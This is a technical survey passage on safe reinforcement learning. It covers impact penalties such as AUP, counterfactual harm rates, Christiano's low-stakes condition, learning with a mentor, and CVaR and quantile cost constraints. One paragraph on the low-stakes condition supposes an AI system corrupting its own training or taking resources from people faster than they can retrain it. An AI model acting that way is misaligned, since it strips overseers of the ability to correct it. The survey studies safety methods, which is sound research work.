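AUP can even penalize careful driving more than spilling the coffee or crashing. Suppose each decision lasts five seconds, long enough for a crash if the driver lets go of the wheel, and the auxiliary reward is 1 for arriving with a clean car. Letting go, which counts as doing nothing, makes this reward impossible, and so does spilling the coffee, so neither action has a penalty. Careful steering, which succeeds with probability 0.99, say, has a penalty of 0.99.

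If each decision lasted a tenth of a second, the driver could let go of the wheel and still recover, so the one-step comparison would penalise the spill correctly. Adding rollouts to catch delayed harm would undo this, because several seconds of doing nothing end in a crash whether or not the coffee is on the seat. Rollouts therefore make the penalty more sensitive to a bad baseline.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better baseline, but note that this kind of policy is hard to define without referring to the task. A trusted policy, whose expected harm is assumed to be acceptable, can also serve as the baseline.

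### A larger test

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test environment. According to the paper, both measures needed more research before they could work in large, changing worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game on a grid of cells that live or die according to how many live neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns rewards for creating grey cells or removing red ones. Its reward ignores green cells, and the side-effect score measures how far their final pattern differs from the one that would have developed without the agent.

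SafeLife has billions of states, too many to learn values for random rewards on each. Instead, the agent acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to predict this reward and then trained on the real task, usually for 3.9 million steps, while $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The baselines were PPO, a standard learning algorithm, without a penalty and PPO with a naive penalty for every cell that differed from its initial state.

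| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward | Naive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells | 28% | higher than PPO's | few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Create grey cells, more green cells | 63% | lower than PPO's | fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar to PPO's | far fewer side effects, less reward than AUP |
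| Create grey cells while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's | usually no reward at all |

The naive penalty did well at avoiding side effects in the first three tasks because only the agent changed anything there. Unlike the naive penalty, AUP let the agent move things and put them back, and it kept working when the world changed by itself.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. In a separate set of runs on the first task, AUP with the same settings had just over half as many side effects as PPO, instead of 28% as many. Turner and colleagues also tested the agents on the same levels used for training. They could not explain why four or eight auxiliary rewards made the results worse, when more had helped in the gridworlds. AUP sometimes learned faster than PPO, so they suspect the penalty may guide the agent towards its task. This makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement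 comes from preserving options. When they raised the final $\lambda$ above 0.5, the agent stopped moving.

### The total and the largest step

Both methods subtract the penalty from the reward at every step, so it adds up over an episode. Ten changes of 0.1 add up to a penalty of 1.0, while a single change of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.8, so the agent prefers the single change if the rewards are equal. A limit of 0.5 on any one step would reverse this, because only the small changes stay within it.

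A per-step cap is closer to the idea of a worst step, but an agent can stay under it by dividing up the work. If an agent fells a hundred trees one at a time, with an impact of 0.01 per tree, it never comes near a cap of 0.05, and the stepwise baseline resets after each tree. The summed penalty is 1, and dividing the work into smaller steps cannot reduce it as long as the forest would otherwise have stayed as it was.

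The sum has the opposite weakness, since enough reward outweighs any impact. In the bridge example with the auxiliary reward for finishing dry and $\lambda = 2$, the penalty lowers the value of crossing to 5.82, and the agent takes the road. If the reward at the far end rises from 10 to 11, crossing is worth 6.63 after the penalty, and the agent takes the bridge. A cap of 0.1 would rule out the bridge in both cases. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty because caps are too rigid. An agent that may never do anything irreversible cannot make an omelette, no matter how large the reward.

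### The case against impact measures

Some objections are practical. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is possible only in small grids. AUP avoids this, but Turner and colleagues note that an agent may affect distant things without changing its own auxiliary values. Some environments have no do-nothing action. The penalty affects only the policy that training produces, so the agent can still make serious mistakes while it learns. If the penalty lowers performance, a developer under competitive pressure has a reason to drop it.

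Other problems concern the idea itself. An impact measure limits how much an agent changes its environment, but does little to distinguish good changes from bad ones. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising gains as well as losses can keep an agent from making improvements that people want. A penalty weight low enough to permit ambitious work may also permit serious damage. Harm can also build up through many useful steps that each look acceptable.

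Turner later lost confidence in the approach. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), he called AUP "pointless for AGI alignment", the problem of making AI with general abilities at or above human level pursue the right aims. He still admired the SafeLife result but thought he should have stopped working on impact measures much earlier. He also admitted that his new view of the field gave him no specific objection to the older methods, so his criticism concerns their usefulness and does not refute the experiments. A commenter who had also worked on impact measures agreed, but thought the work had helped clear up confusion.

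Later work has used the idea for more modest purposes. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows any scoring function in place of the auxiliary action values and adjusts the weight $\lambda$ during operation, using statistical methods that bound the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This addresses the problem of choosing $\lambda$, but it does not limit how bad a single outcome can be.

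### Harm to the same individual

One can also compare an action with an alternative by its outcome for the individual it affects. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count an action as harmful to a patient if the patient does worse than they would have done under a reference action. For patients in state $x$, the harm rate of action $a$ relative to the reference $a'$ is

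$$\mathrm{HR}(x; a, a') = \Pr\big(Y(a) < Y(a') \mid x\big),$$

where $Y(a)$ is the outcome if the patient receives $a$. The learning program then maximises the total of $Y(a) - \beta\,\mathrm{HR}(x;a,a')$.

A treatment can be better on average and still harm many people. In the paper's example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but leaves patients worse off than medication would in half the cases. Surgery only the first time gives a total of 29 and leaves patients worse off in a quarter of cases.

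On the bridge, with the road as the reference and the return of the whole episode as the outcome, the harm rate of crossing is 0.19. This is easy to calculate because the road always returns 6. When both outcomes vary, nobody can observe the harm rate directly, since each patient receives only one treatment at a time. Li and colleagues therefore have to assume a correlation $\rho$ between a patient's two possible outcomes. If these are normally distributed with means $r$ and $r'$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$, then

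$$\mathrm{HR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r' - r}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 - 2\rho\sigma\sigma'}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose a treatment is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 1. The harm rate is 24% if $\rho = 0$, 16% if $\rho = 0.5$ and about 1% if $\rho = 0.9$. The recorded data would look the same in all three cases. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values.

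The method was tested on HIV treatment data for 8,916 synthetic patients over 60 months, with four drug combinations, one of which was the reference.

| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Historical treatment | 3.35 | 0.383 |
| Random treatment | 3.36 | 0.339 |
| Best average outcome | 6.06 | 0.268 |
| Harm-aware, β = 3, ρ = 0 | 5.32 | 0.122 |
| Harm-aware, β = 7, ρ = 0 | 5.10 | 0.065 |

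Across the three tested values of $\rho$, setting $\beta$ to 5 or 7 cut the harm rate by 58% to 76% compared with the policy that ignores harm, and lowered the outcome by 13% to 19%. The test of $\rho$ is less informative than it looks, because the harm rates of the three other policies are identical at every $\rho$, although they should depend on $\rho$ according to the formula. This suggests that only the learned policy changed between the tests, while the measure of harm stayed fixed.

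The harm rate gives a slightly worse blood test the same weight as a death, so Li and colleagues also define a harm value, the average size of the loss. For crossing the bridge this is 0.19 × 16, or 3.04.

Both quantities, however, use only the outcome of the current step, not the return that follows. At the fork, entering the bridge gives no immediate reward, while the road gives 6, so the harm rate of entering is 1, even though 81% of crossings end better than the road. Delayed damage can also go uncounted. If a drug ruins a patient's later health without affecting the current month's outcome, its harm rate that month is zero. The later bad months count as harm only if the reference treatment would have done better in those months, and by then it may be too late for any treatment to help.

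## Single decisions with large or irreversible costs

Retraining can correct an agent's mistakes if the designers notice them in time and no single mistake does lasting damage. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, formalised this idea as a condition he calls low stakes. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions, so that only its average behaviour over a long period matters. Continued training on recent data may then be enough. Otherwise, the agent has to avoid some mistakes the first time, and the main theoretical results assume that it can ask somebody for help.

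### The low-stakes condition

Suppose a system makes $T$ decisions. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if it outputs $y$ at step $t$ and is aligned from then on, meaning that it makes every later decision as its designers would want. The stakes bound, $\rho$, is the largest difference in expected utility that any single decision can make:

$$\rho = \max_{t,\,y,\,y'} \big[U_t(y) - U_t(y')\big].$$

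The risk measure $\rho$ is the largest value gap at any step, with an aligned system as the continuation policy. If the designers in the bridge example care only about the agent's return, the aligned policy is to cross and always walk. The largest gap is then on the second half of the bridge, so $\rho$ is 18.

The definition lets one split the loss of a whole run into a separate loss for each step. Let $y_t$ be the system's actual output and $y_t^*$ the aligned one. Since $U_t$ assumes aligned behaviour after step $t$, on average

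$$U_t(y_t) = U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*).$$

The regret is the utility of a system that is aligned throughout minus the utility of the actual system. When one adds up the differences at each step, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$U_1(y_1^*) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\big].$$

For example, an agent that walks on the first half of the bridge and jumps on the second always gets −10, so its regret is 6.2 + 10 = 16.2. Its only mistake is the jump, which lowers the expected return by 18. It reaches the second half nine times in ten, so the sum is 0.9 × 18, which is also 16.2. Stepping onto the bridge adds nothing to the sum, although it leads this agent to where it will jump. The value gap at the fork doesn't include that danger, but the sum includes it at the later step.

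The retraining delay, $k$, is the number of steps before new data can affect the system's decisions. The designers can train on everything up to step $t$ in time for the decision at step $t+k$. Until then a faulty system can make about $k$ bad decisions, which together cost at most $\rho k$. Christiano's goal is a total regret of order

$$\rho k \sqrt{T}.$$

Because $\sqrt{T}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average regret per decision shrinks towards zero. With $k = 1$ and no constant factor, the bound equals the total loss from $\sqrt{T}$ of the worst possible mistakes. In 10,000 attempts at the bridge the agent makes at most 30,000 decisions, so the bound allows about 173 jumps, or a loss of 0.31 per attempt. For a single attempt the bound is about 31, which is more than the range of possible returns, so it guarantees nothing. The bound also doesn't limit when the mistakes occur, so a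 system that has so far made 100 fewer mistakes than the bound allows could make the next 100 in a row.

### Proof and conjecture

Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model slightly after each batch of data, is known to have a regret bound of this form when the loss is convex and regret is measured against a fixed model. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so moving downhill leads towards the lowest point. The proof does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex.

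Christiano conjectures that something similar holds for neural networks anyway. He argues that if training fails to find the best network, this handicaps the aligned system as well as the unaligned one, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He thought the experiments he knew of were consistent with this, and was prepared to change his mind if later ones were not.

The argument also relies on training with the true $U_t$, which nobody can compute because a decision's consequences may take years to appear. At best, designers can hope for a system that does as well in expectation as an aligned one, given what they know at the time.

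Under the low-stakes condition, designers don't have to worry much about distributional shift, a difference between the inputs in training and those in use. The system may behave badly for a while when the inputs change, but retraining corrects it before it does much damage. The condition therefore requires that no system can corrupt its own training, or take resources from people, faster than they can retrain it.

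A small $\rho$ does not by itself make a system safe. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. Even then, AI systems could do a lot of harm if people could not understand the pieces. Retraining reduces only the losses that the training signal measures. If each decision does 0.01 units of harm that the signal doesn't measure, a million decisions do 10,000 units of harm, and the regret grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$.

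*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. The argument relies on training in which AI systems debate each other, and it explicitly applies only when stakes are low, meaning that an unacceptable outcome would take many bad actions. It also assumes that continued training will hold the error rate steady during deployment, which developers can no longer count on when one action can be disastrous. The paper suggests that some very consequential work could still be low-stakes, such as alignment research by an early, carefully contained system. It also suggests applying techniques similar to continued training to candidate actions before the system carries them out.

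### Traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example of a task where the condition fails. An agent receives a reward of 1 at every step as long as it chooses action $a$. If it ever chooses $b$, it receives 0 forever. In another environment the two actions are swapped. The agent cannot tell beforehand which environment it is in, so every learning algorithm does badly in at least one of them. Kosoy calls a state like the one after $b$ a trap.

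Most guarantees in reinforcement learning exclude or ignore irreversible mistakes. Some require that the agent can recover from any state, and others return it to the start after each episode. Others judge the agent only by what it could still have achieved after its earlier mistakes, so an agent in a trap counts as performing perfectly because all its remaining actions are equally bad. Kosoy notes that algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, since they never stop exploring at random.

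### Survival as a product

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the sum of rewards with a product. At each step the agent sees an input $x_t$ and picks an action $y_t$. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The probability of getting through the whole run is then

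$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

By the chain rule of probability, the chance of surviving a run is the product of the chances of surviving each step, given survival up to that step, so the steps don't have to be independent. Crossing the bridge takes two steps and has a survival probability of 0.81. In longer runs, the risk at each step must be far smaller to keep survival likely.

| Risk at each step | Survival over 100 steps | Over 10,000 steps | Over 1,000,000 steps |
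|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.005% | practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |

An agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each step will almost certainly not survive 10,000 of them. For a 99% chance of surviving that long, the risk at each step has to be about one in a million.

The usual goal in learning theory is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of steps $T$, so that the average regret per step goes to zero. This is too weak to ensure survival. Suppose the payoffs fall short of 1 by a total of $\sqrt{T}$. After 10,000 steps the average shortfall is only 0.01, but the total is 100 and the chance of survival is below $e^{-100}$. A longer run lowers the average but makes survival even less likely. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero as the planned length of the run increases.

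They measure regret against a mentor, whose policy is $\pi^m$. At any step the agent can ask the mentor, who shows what they would do with that input. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in practice one can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was. The number of questions must grow more slowly than $T$, so that the agent asks about a shrinking share of its decisions.

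### Why asking is not enough

Asking few questions and avoiding catastrophe generally conflict. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks its mentor a question goes to zero, its worst-case chance of avoiding catastrophe also goes to zero, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof draws inputs uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1 and cuts the interval into $f$ equal sections. In each section, one of the two available actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, which is greatest in the middle of the section. A separate coin toss for each section decides which action is safe, so asking about one section reveals nothing about the others. The agent has to guess in any section it has not asked about, and it is wrong about half the time.

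There must be more sections than the agent can ask about, but not so many that the assumption that similar inputs have similar risks forces each wrong action to be almost harmless. Plaut and colleagues choose $f = \sqrt{QT}$, where $Q$ is the expected number of questions. In a run of a million steps with 100 questions, this gives 10,000 sections, of which the agent can ask about 1% at most. If risk can change by at most 1 over the whole interval, a wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000 and never more than 1 in 20,000, so no single decision is very dangerous. But the agent takes about half a million wrong actions, so the risks add up to about 12 and the chance of survival is a few in a million.

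### When a mentor is enough

The positive result needs two assumptions, and Plaut and colleagues show that the result fails without the first of them, local generalisation. What the mentor does with one input must also be nearly as safe with a similar input:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

If a doctor ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it is probably safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place. The constant $L$ limits how fast the risk can rise with distance. The agent does not need the value of $L$, but it must be able to measure how far a new input is from earlier ones.

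The other assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that an agent could learn if no mistake were catastrophic. The proof covers classes with a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. It also covers classes with a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the policies can label in every possible way, provided the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region. The coin tosses in the negative result violate this assumption because the class of possible mentors gets richer without limit as the run gets longer.

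The algorithm keeps a weight for each of a finite set of candidate policies. Occasionally, at random, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree. At other times it picks a policy according to the weights. It takes the action this policy proposes if the mentor took the same action with a sufficiently similar input, and otherwise asks the mentor.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how dangerous each one can be. Suppose the inputs are one-dimensional and the run lasts a million steps. With $L$ and all other constants set to 1 and logarithms left out, the bounds allow about 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most 1 in 10,000. The total added risk is at most about 1%, and the agent asks at about 100,000 steps, or 10% of them. In a longer run, both percentages are lower.

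The guarantee weakens quickly as inputs gain dimensions. With $n$ dimensions, the bound on the added risk shrinks only as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$. For ten dimensions, the same simplified calculation gives $10^{42}$ steps before the bound falls to 1%. The actual added risk may be far lower, but the bound offers no practical assurance for a camera image with thousands of dimensions.

### Actions that change what comes next

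In this model the agent only has to survive. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) extends it to Markov decision processes, where the agent also collects rewards and its actions determine which states it reaches. Some states may be impossible to leave, and nobody resets the agent.

Regret here is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and each follows its own path. If the mentor's first action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and the agent's leads to one that gives 0, the agent's regret after $T$ steps is $T - 1$. A comparison along the agent's path alone would count only the first step toward regret.

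The proof builds the new algorithm in stages. It starts with a method that learns the mentor's policy when it is given the right answer at every step. Running this method on only a random sample of the steps means asking the mentor fewer questions but making more mistakes. The distance check then makes the remaining mistakes nearly harmless, as before. The last stage shows, without changing the algorithm, that if an algorithm's added risk of catastrophe is at most $R$ in every environment that meets the assumptions, then its regret is at most $(T+1)R$ in a decision process with rewards between 0 and 1.

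This is because one can treat departing from the mentor's path as the catastrophe. If similar states lead to similar next states under the same action, the agent's distribution of states stays within about $R$ of the mentor's. Being in the wrong state adds at most 1 to the regret per step, or $TR$ over the run, and choosing worse actions in the states the agent reaches adds at most another $R$. As $R$ goes to zero, so does the average regret per step. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for decision processes with irreversible actions and infinitely many states.

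### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy had already proved a guarantee for finitely many states. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand any decision to an advisor, who acts in its place while it watches. The advisor must satisfy two conditions in every state:

- they never take an action that lowers the best value achievable in the long run;
- they take a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some $\epsilon$.

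The first condition guarantees that any action the advisor takes in a state is not a trap there, so the agent can learn safe actions by watching. The second ensures that if the agent watches for long enough, it will see a good action as well as safe ones.

The agent starts with a finite list of $N$ hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. At regular intervals, it samples one hypothesis according to its current beliefs and plans as if that hypothesis were true. It takes a planned action itself if every hypothesis still on the list gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor and updates its beliefs based on what it then observes. It deletes any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

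With discount factor $\gamma$, the agent looks roughly $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. Kosoy proves that the regret, as a share of the maximum, is at most of order $h^{-1/4}$ and that the number of delegations is at most of order $h^{1/4}$. Multiplying the horizon by 10,000 therefore cuts the bound on regret to a tenth and allows only ten times as many delegations. But the regret bound also grows with the number of hypotheses $N$, by a factor of $N^{3/2}$. With 100 hypotheses this factor is 1,000, so the bound is no lower than the maximum possible regret until the horizon exceeds about $10^{12}$ steps.

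Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor. An advisor who picks at random among safe actions satisfies both conditions, and the agent still approaches the best possible reward. The agents of Plaut and colleagues are only guaranteed to approach the mentor's performance, but their mentor may take some risks. These agents also need neither a finite set of states nor a list of complete hypotheses about the world.

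Kosoy's first condition is strict in the bridge example. Suppose the agent returns to the fork every day and a fall is permanent. Each crossing then has a 19% chance of ending all future reward, so an advisor who ever crosses while the road is open violates the condition.

The condition is also hard to meet when a disaster may strike at any moment until somebody prevents it. Every delay then loses long-run value, so the advisor would have to prevent the disaster at once in the best possible way. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, an earlier essay on the same approach, relaxes the condition for such cases. It separates dangerous states, where disaster is impending, from safe ones, and lets the advisor lose some long-run value in the dangerous ones. Under certain assumptions, the agent then prevents the disaster with a probability close to 1, although the advisor alone would fail with a probability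 close to 1.

### What a mentor can and cannot supply

A mentor supplies knowledge of danger that the agent could otherwise get only by experiencing it. Plaut and colleagues also judge the agent against the mentor's own record. If the mentor has a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe per step, an agent with no regret still has a 10% chance of catastrophe within 10,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that people should perhaps avoid applications where no such mentor exists.

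The agent has to recognise when to ask for help. The theory assumes that the agent measures similarity perfectly and that inputs it measures as similar carry similar risks. If the risk from a spot on an X-ray jumps at exactly 3 mm, a measure based on size alone makes a dangerous case look familiar. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs exist, but Plaut and colleagues consider it an open question whether they measure the right kind of distance. The agent must also observe the state completely, and the algorithm is too slow for practical use.

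An agent can also ask for help too late. Once it is on the second half of the bridge, a mentor who would have taken the road can only advise it to walk, which still carries a 10% risk. To avoid that risk, the agent has to ask at the fork, even though nothing bad can happen in the next step. The guarantee for decision processes counts this kind of mistake because it compares the agent's path with the mentor's, but the mistake counts only as part of an average over a long run.

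Some agents may not know that they have done something irreversible. *When to Ask for Help* gives the example of a robot that knocks an important object off a table. Its agents ask whether a state is reversible, and learn to detect and avoid irreversible states while asking as few questions as possible. Answering these questions may be easier than giving a demonstration, since a person can see that an object is out of reach without knowing how to control the robot's arm.

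People also learn from near misses. Plaut and colleagues point out that someone who recovers from serious food poisoning becomes more careful about food. Their model does not account for this kind of learning, but they suggest it could teach agents caution when no mentor is available.

### From a bound on each step to a bound on the run

A limit on the risk of each step gives a limit for the whole run if it holds at every step, whatever has happened before. If the chance of catastrophe at step $t$, given survival until then, is at most $q_t$, then

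$$\Pr(\text{catastrophe}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t.$$

The result is useful only when the sum is well below 1. A designer who knows the length of the run can divide a total allowance evenly among the steps. For example, an allowance of 1% over 10,000 steps gives each step a limit of one in a million. If the run has no planned end, the limits have to keep shrinking. With $q_t = 0.006/t^2$, for instance, the total stays below 1% however long the run lasts.

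Measured error rates rarely have this form. They are usually averages over many situations, and most errors are not catastrophes, so multiplying the rates across steps can give a badly wrong estimate. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested language-model agents on chains of dependent software tasks. One model completed 94.9% of the tasks when it did them singly, which predicts a 35% success rate for a chain of 20 if failures are independent. It completed 72.7% of such chains, partly because the grading ignored some earlier errors if the final result was right.

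An agent's ability to recover from errors can matter more than how often it makes them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a model with three rates: making an error, recovering from it, and an uncorrected error turning into failure. If an agent makes an error once in 1,000 steps, and at each step afterwards has a 50% chance of recovering and a 1% chance of failing, about 2% of its errors lead to failure. It then completes 10,000 steps without failing about 82% of the time. With no chance of recovery, that figure falls to about 0.005%. Catastrophes are by definition errors with no recovery, so the calculation without recovery is the one that applies to them.

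The risk per step may also change during a run. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task could explain how AI agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. Doubling a task's length would then square the probability of success. He called the evidence only suggestive, and in 2026 he concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on.

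*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that data pooled from different tasks cannot establish such a decline. Suppose half of the tasks carry a 10% risk of failure at every step and the other half 0.1%. The average risk at the first step is about 5%. By step 50 nearly all the runs on hard tasks have failed, so the average among the survivors is about 0.15%, although the risk has not changed within any task. Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the risk falls within a task or only the mix of surviving runs changes. Without such runs, a long record without failure may show only that the task was easy, and an agent on a hard task would still face a 10% risk at its next step.

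## Safety constraints that hold at every step

A constraint limits the harm an agent may cause regardless of reward, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty. How much a constraint protects depends on whether the limit applies to an average over many episodes, to each episode or to each step.

### A limit on the total or on each step

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the agent receives a cost $c$ as well as a reward $r$, for example a cost of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The designer sets a limit $d$ on the expected total cost:

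$$\max_\pi E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

Because the two signals are separate, the designer doesn't have to decide how much progress a collision is worth.

In the bridge example, let each fall into the river cost 1. Crossing then has an expected cost of 0.19, so a limit of 0.2 per episode allows it. A limit of 0.05 on the expected cost of every step forbids it, because each walking step has a 0.1 chance of a fall. The limit per step can also be the looser one. A bridge with 100 sections and a 0.04 chance of a fall on each would satisfy the limit per step, although 98% of crossings would end in the river.

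A limit on the average also lets the agent offset dangerous episodes with safe ones. If the limit per episode drops from 0.2 to 0.1, the best policy still crosses the bridge in about 53% of episodes and takes the road in the others, but each crossing is as dangerous as before. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) rules this out by limiting the expected cost at every step, so a low cost at one step cannot make up for an excess at another.

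The strictest version constrains the states themselves. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires $h(x_t) \le 0$ at every time step, where $h$ is positive in any state $x$ that breaks the safety rule. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) uses the same kind of constraint because a policy can meet an aggregate limit while some of its trajectories break the rule. Both papers assume that the current state and action fully determine the next state. When the next state is partly random, as on the bridge, a rule against ever being in the river forbids crossing, just as minimax does.

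A state can also satisfy the rule when it is too late to keep satisfying it. A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a wall 20 metres away has not hit anything yet, but it needs nearly 50 metres to stop. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) therefore distinguishes the safe set, the states that meet the constraints now, from the feasible set, the states from which the policy will keep meeting them. The feasible set depends on the policy the agent follows from then on. On a bridge where nobody ever slips, the first half is feasible for an agent that will walk across but not for one that will jump off.

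### Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic

*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) keeps the limit on total cost but applies it to CVaR, the mean cost over the worst share of outcomes, instead of the average. The paper motivates this with a two-step task in which the agent can either move at each step, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay, for no reward or cost. The limit is 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 satisfies the limit on average, but in 81% of episodes it moves twice and exceeds the limit. The example shows that a policy can meet a limit on average cost and still exceed it in most episodes, though here by only 0.05.

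Their algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, or WCSAC, extends a maximum-entropy learning method. One critic estimates the value of each action as usual. A second, the safety critic, estimates the distribution of the discounted cost from the current step onwards. It treats this distribution as Gaussian, so it has to learn only a mean $Q_c$ and a variance $V_c$, with a neural network for each. Both networks learn from versions of the Bellman equation. For a Gaussian distribution, the CVaR of the cost has a simple form:

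$$\Gamma(s,a) = Q_c(s,a) + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V_c(s,a)},$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The factor in front of the standard deviation is about 0.2 at $\alpha = 0.9$, 0.8 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1.75 at $\alpha = 0.1$.

The policy learns to maximise the action value minus $\kappa\,\Gamma(s,a)$, plus a bonus for randomness. The safety weight $\kappa$ adjusts itself during training. The program lowers the average of

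$$\kappa\,\big(d - \Gamma(s,a)\big)$$

over stored experience, which raises $\kappa$ when the estimated CVaR is above the limit on average and reduces it when the estimate is below.

"Worst-case" in the algorithm's name therefore means a tail average of total cost, not the worst possible outcome or the worst single step. The formal definition requires $\Gamma \le d$ at every step, but $\Gamma$ covers only future costs, so an agent that has already used up 14 of a limit of 15 still faces a limit of 15 for the rest of the episode. In practice the constraint is weaker still, because the program uses one $\kappa$ for all states. When it updates $\kappa$, low values of $\Gamma$ in safe states can offset high values in dangerous ones.

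The Gaussian assumption is poor for rare disasters. If 1% of episodes end in a fall, the true CVaR at level 0.01 is 1 fall, but the Gaussian formula gives 0.28. With a limit of 0.5, this policy would be accepted even though it violates the limit.

Yang, Simão and colleagues tested WCSAC in two simulated navigation tasks from Safety Gym. A simple robot drives to a goal and incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends in a hazardous area. The cost limit was 15, and training took 3 million steps for each of three random seeds. The table shows the results of 300 test runs in the task where the goal and hazards stay in place. SAC is the underlying method without a constraint, while SAC-Lagrangian and CPO limit the average cost.

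| Method | Average cost | Average cost of worst 10% | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| CPO | 16.3 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian met its limit on average, but its worst 30 runs, which account for almost all of its total cost, had two and a half times the cost of the unconstrained agent's worst 30. Only WCSAC at $\alpha = 0.1$ kept the average cost of its worst tenth of runs below 15, and it had the lowest return in the table. Three seeds are too few for a precise comparison. WCSAC at $\alpha = 0.9$ had a higher return than SAC-Lagrangian despite its stricter limit, so at least one of the two methods did not find its best policy.

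### Limiting the share of bad episodes

A designer may care mainly about how often an episode exceeds the limit. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t c_t > d\Big) \le \epsilon.$$

Limiting the probability that total cost exceeds $d$ to at most $\epsilon$ is the same as requiring the $1-\epsilon$ quantile of total cost to be at most $d$. Like value at risk, this constraint does not account for how far costs exceed the threshold. A limit on the CVaR of the worst $\epsilon$ share is stricter, because the mean of the tail is never lower than the threshold where the tail begins. Jung and colleagues suggest that an insurer setting premiums would want CVaR, whereas a maker of self-driving cars would want to limit the probability of an accident.

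Jung and colleagues' algorithm, QCPO, replaces the Gaussian distribution with one whose tail can shrink at different rates. They compared it with WCSAC and with a method that limits average cost, in three navigation tasks with a cost limit of 15. The average-cost method kept the average close to 15 but exceeded the limit in about 35% of episodes. The targets for the other two methods were to exceed it in no more than 10% or 20% of episodes. In theory WCSAC should have stayed well below both targets. It did so in the simplest task but missed them in the other two, which Jung and colleagues attribute to the Gaussian approximation. QCPO stayed close to both targets.

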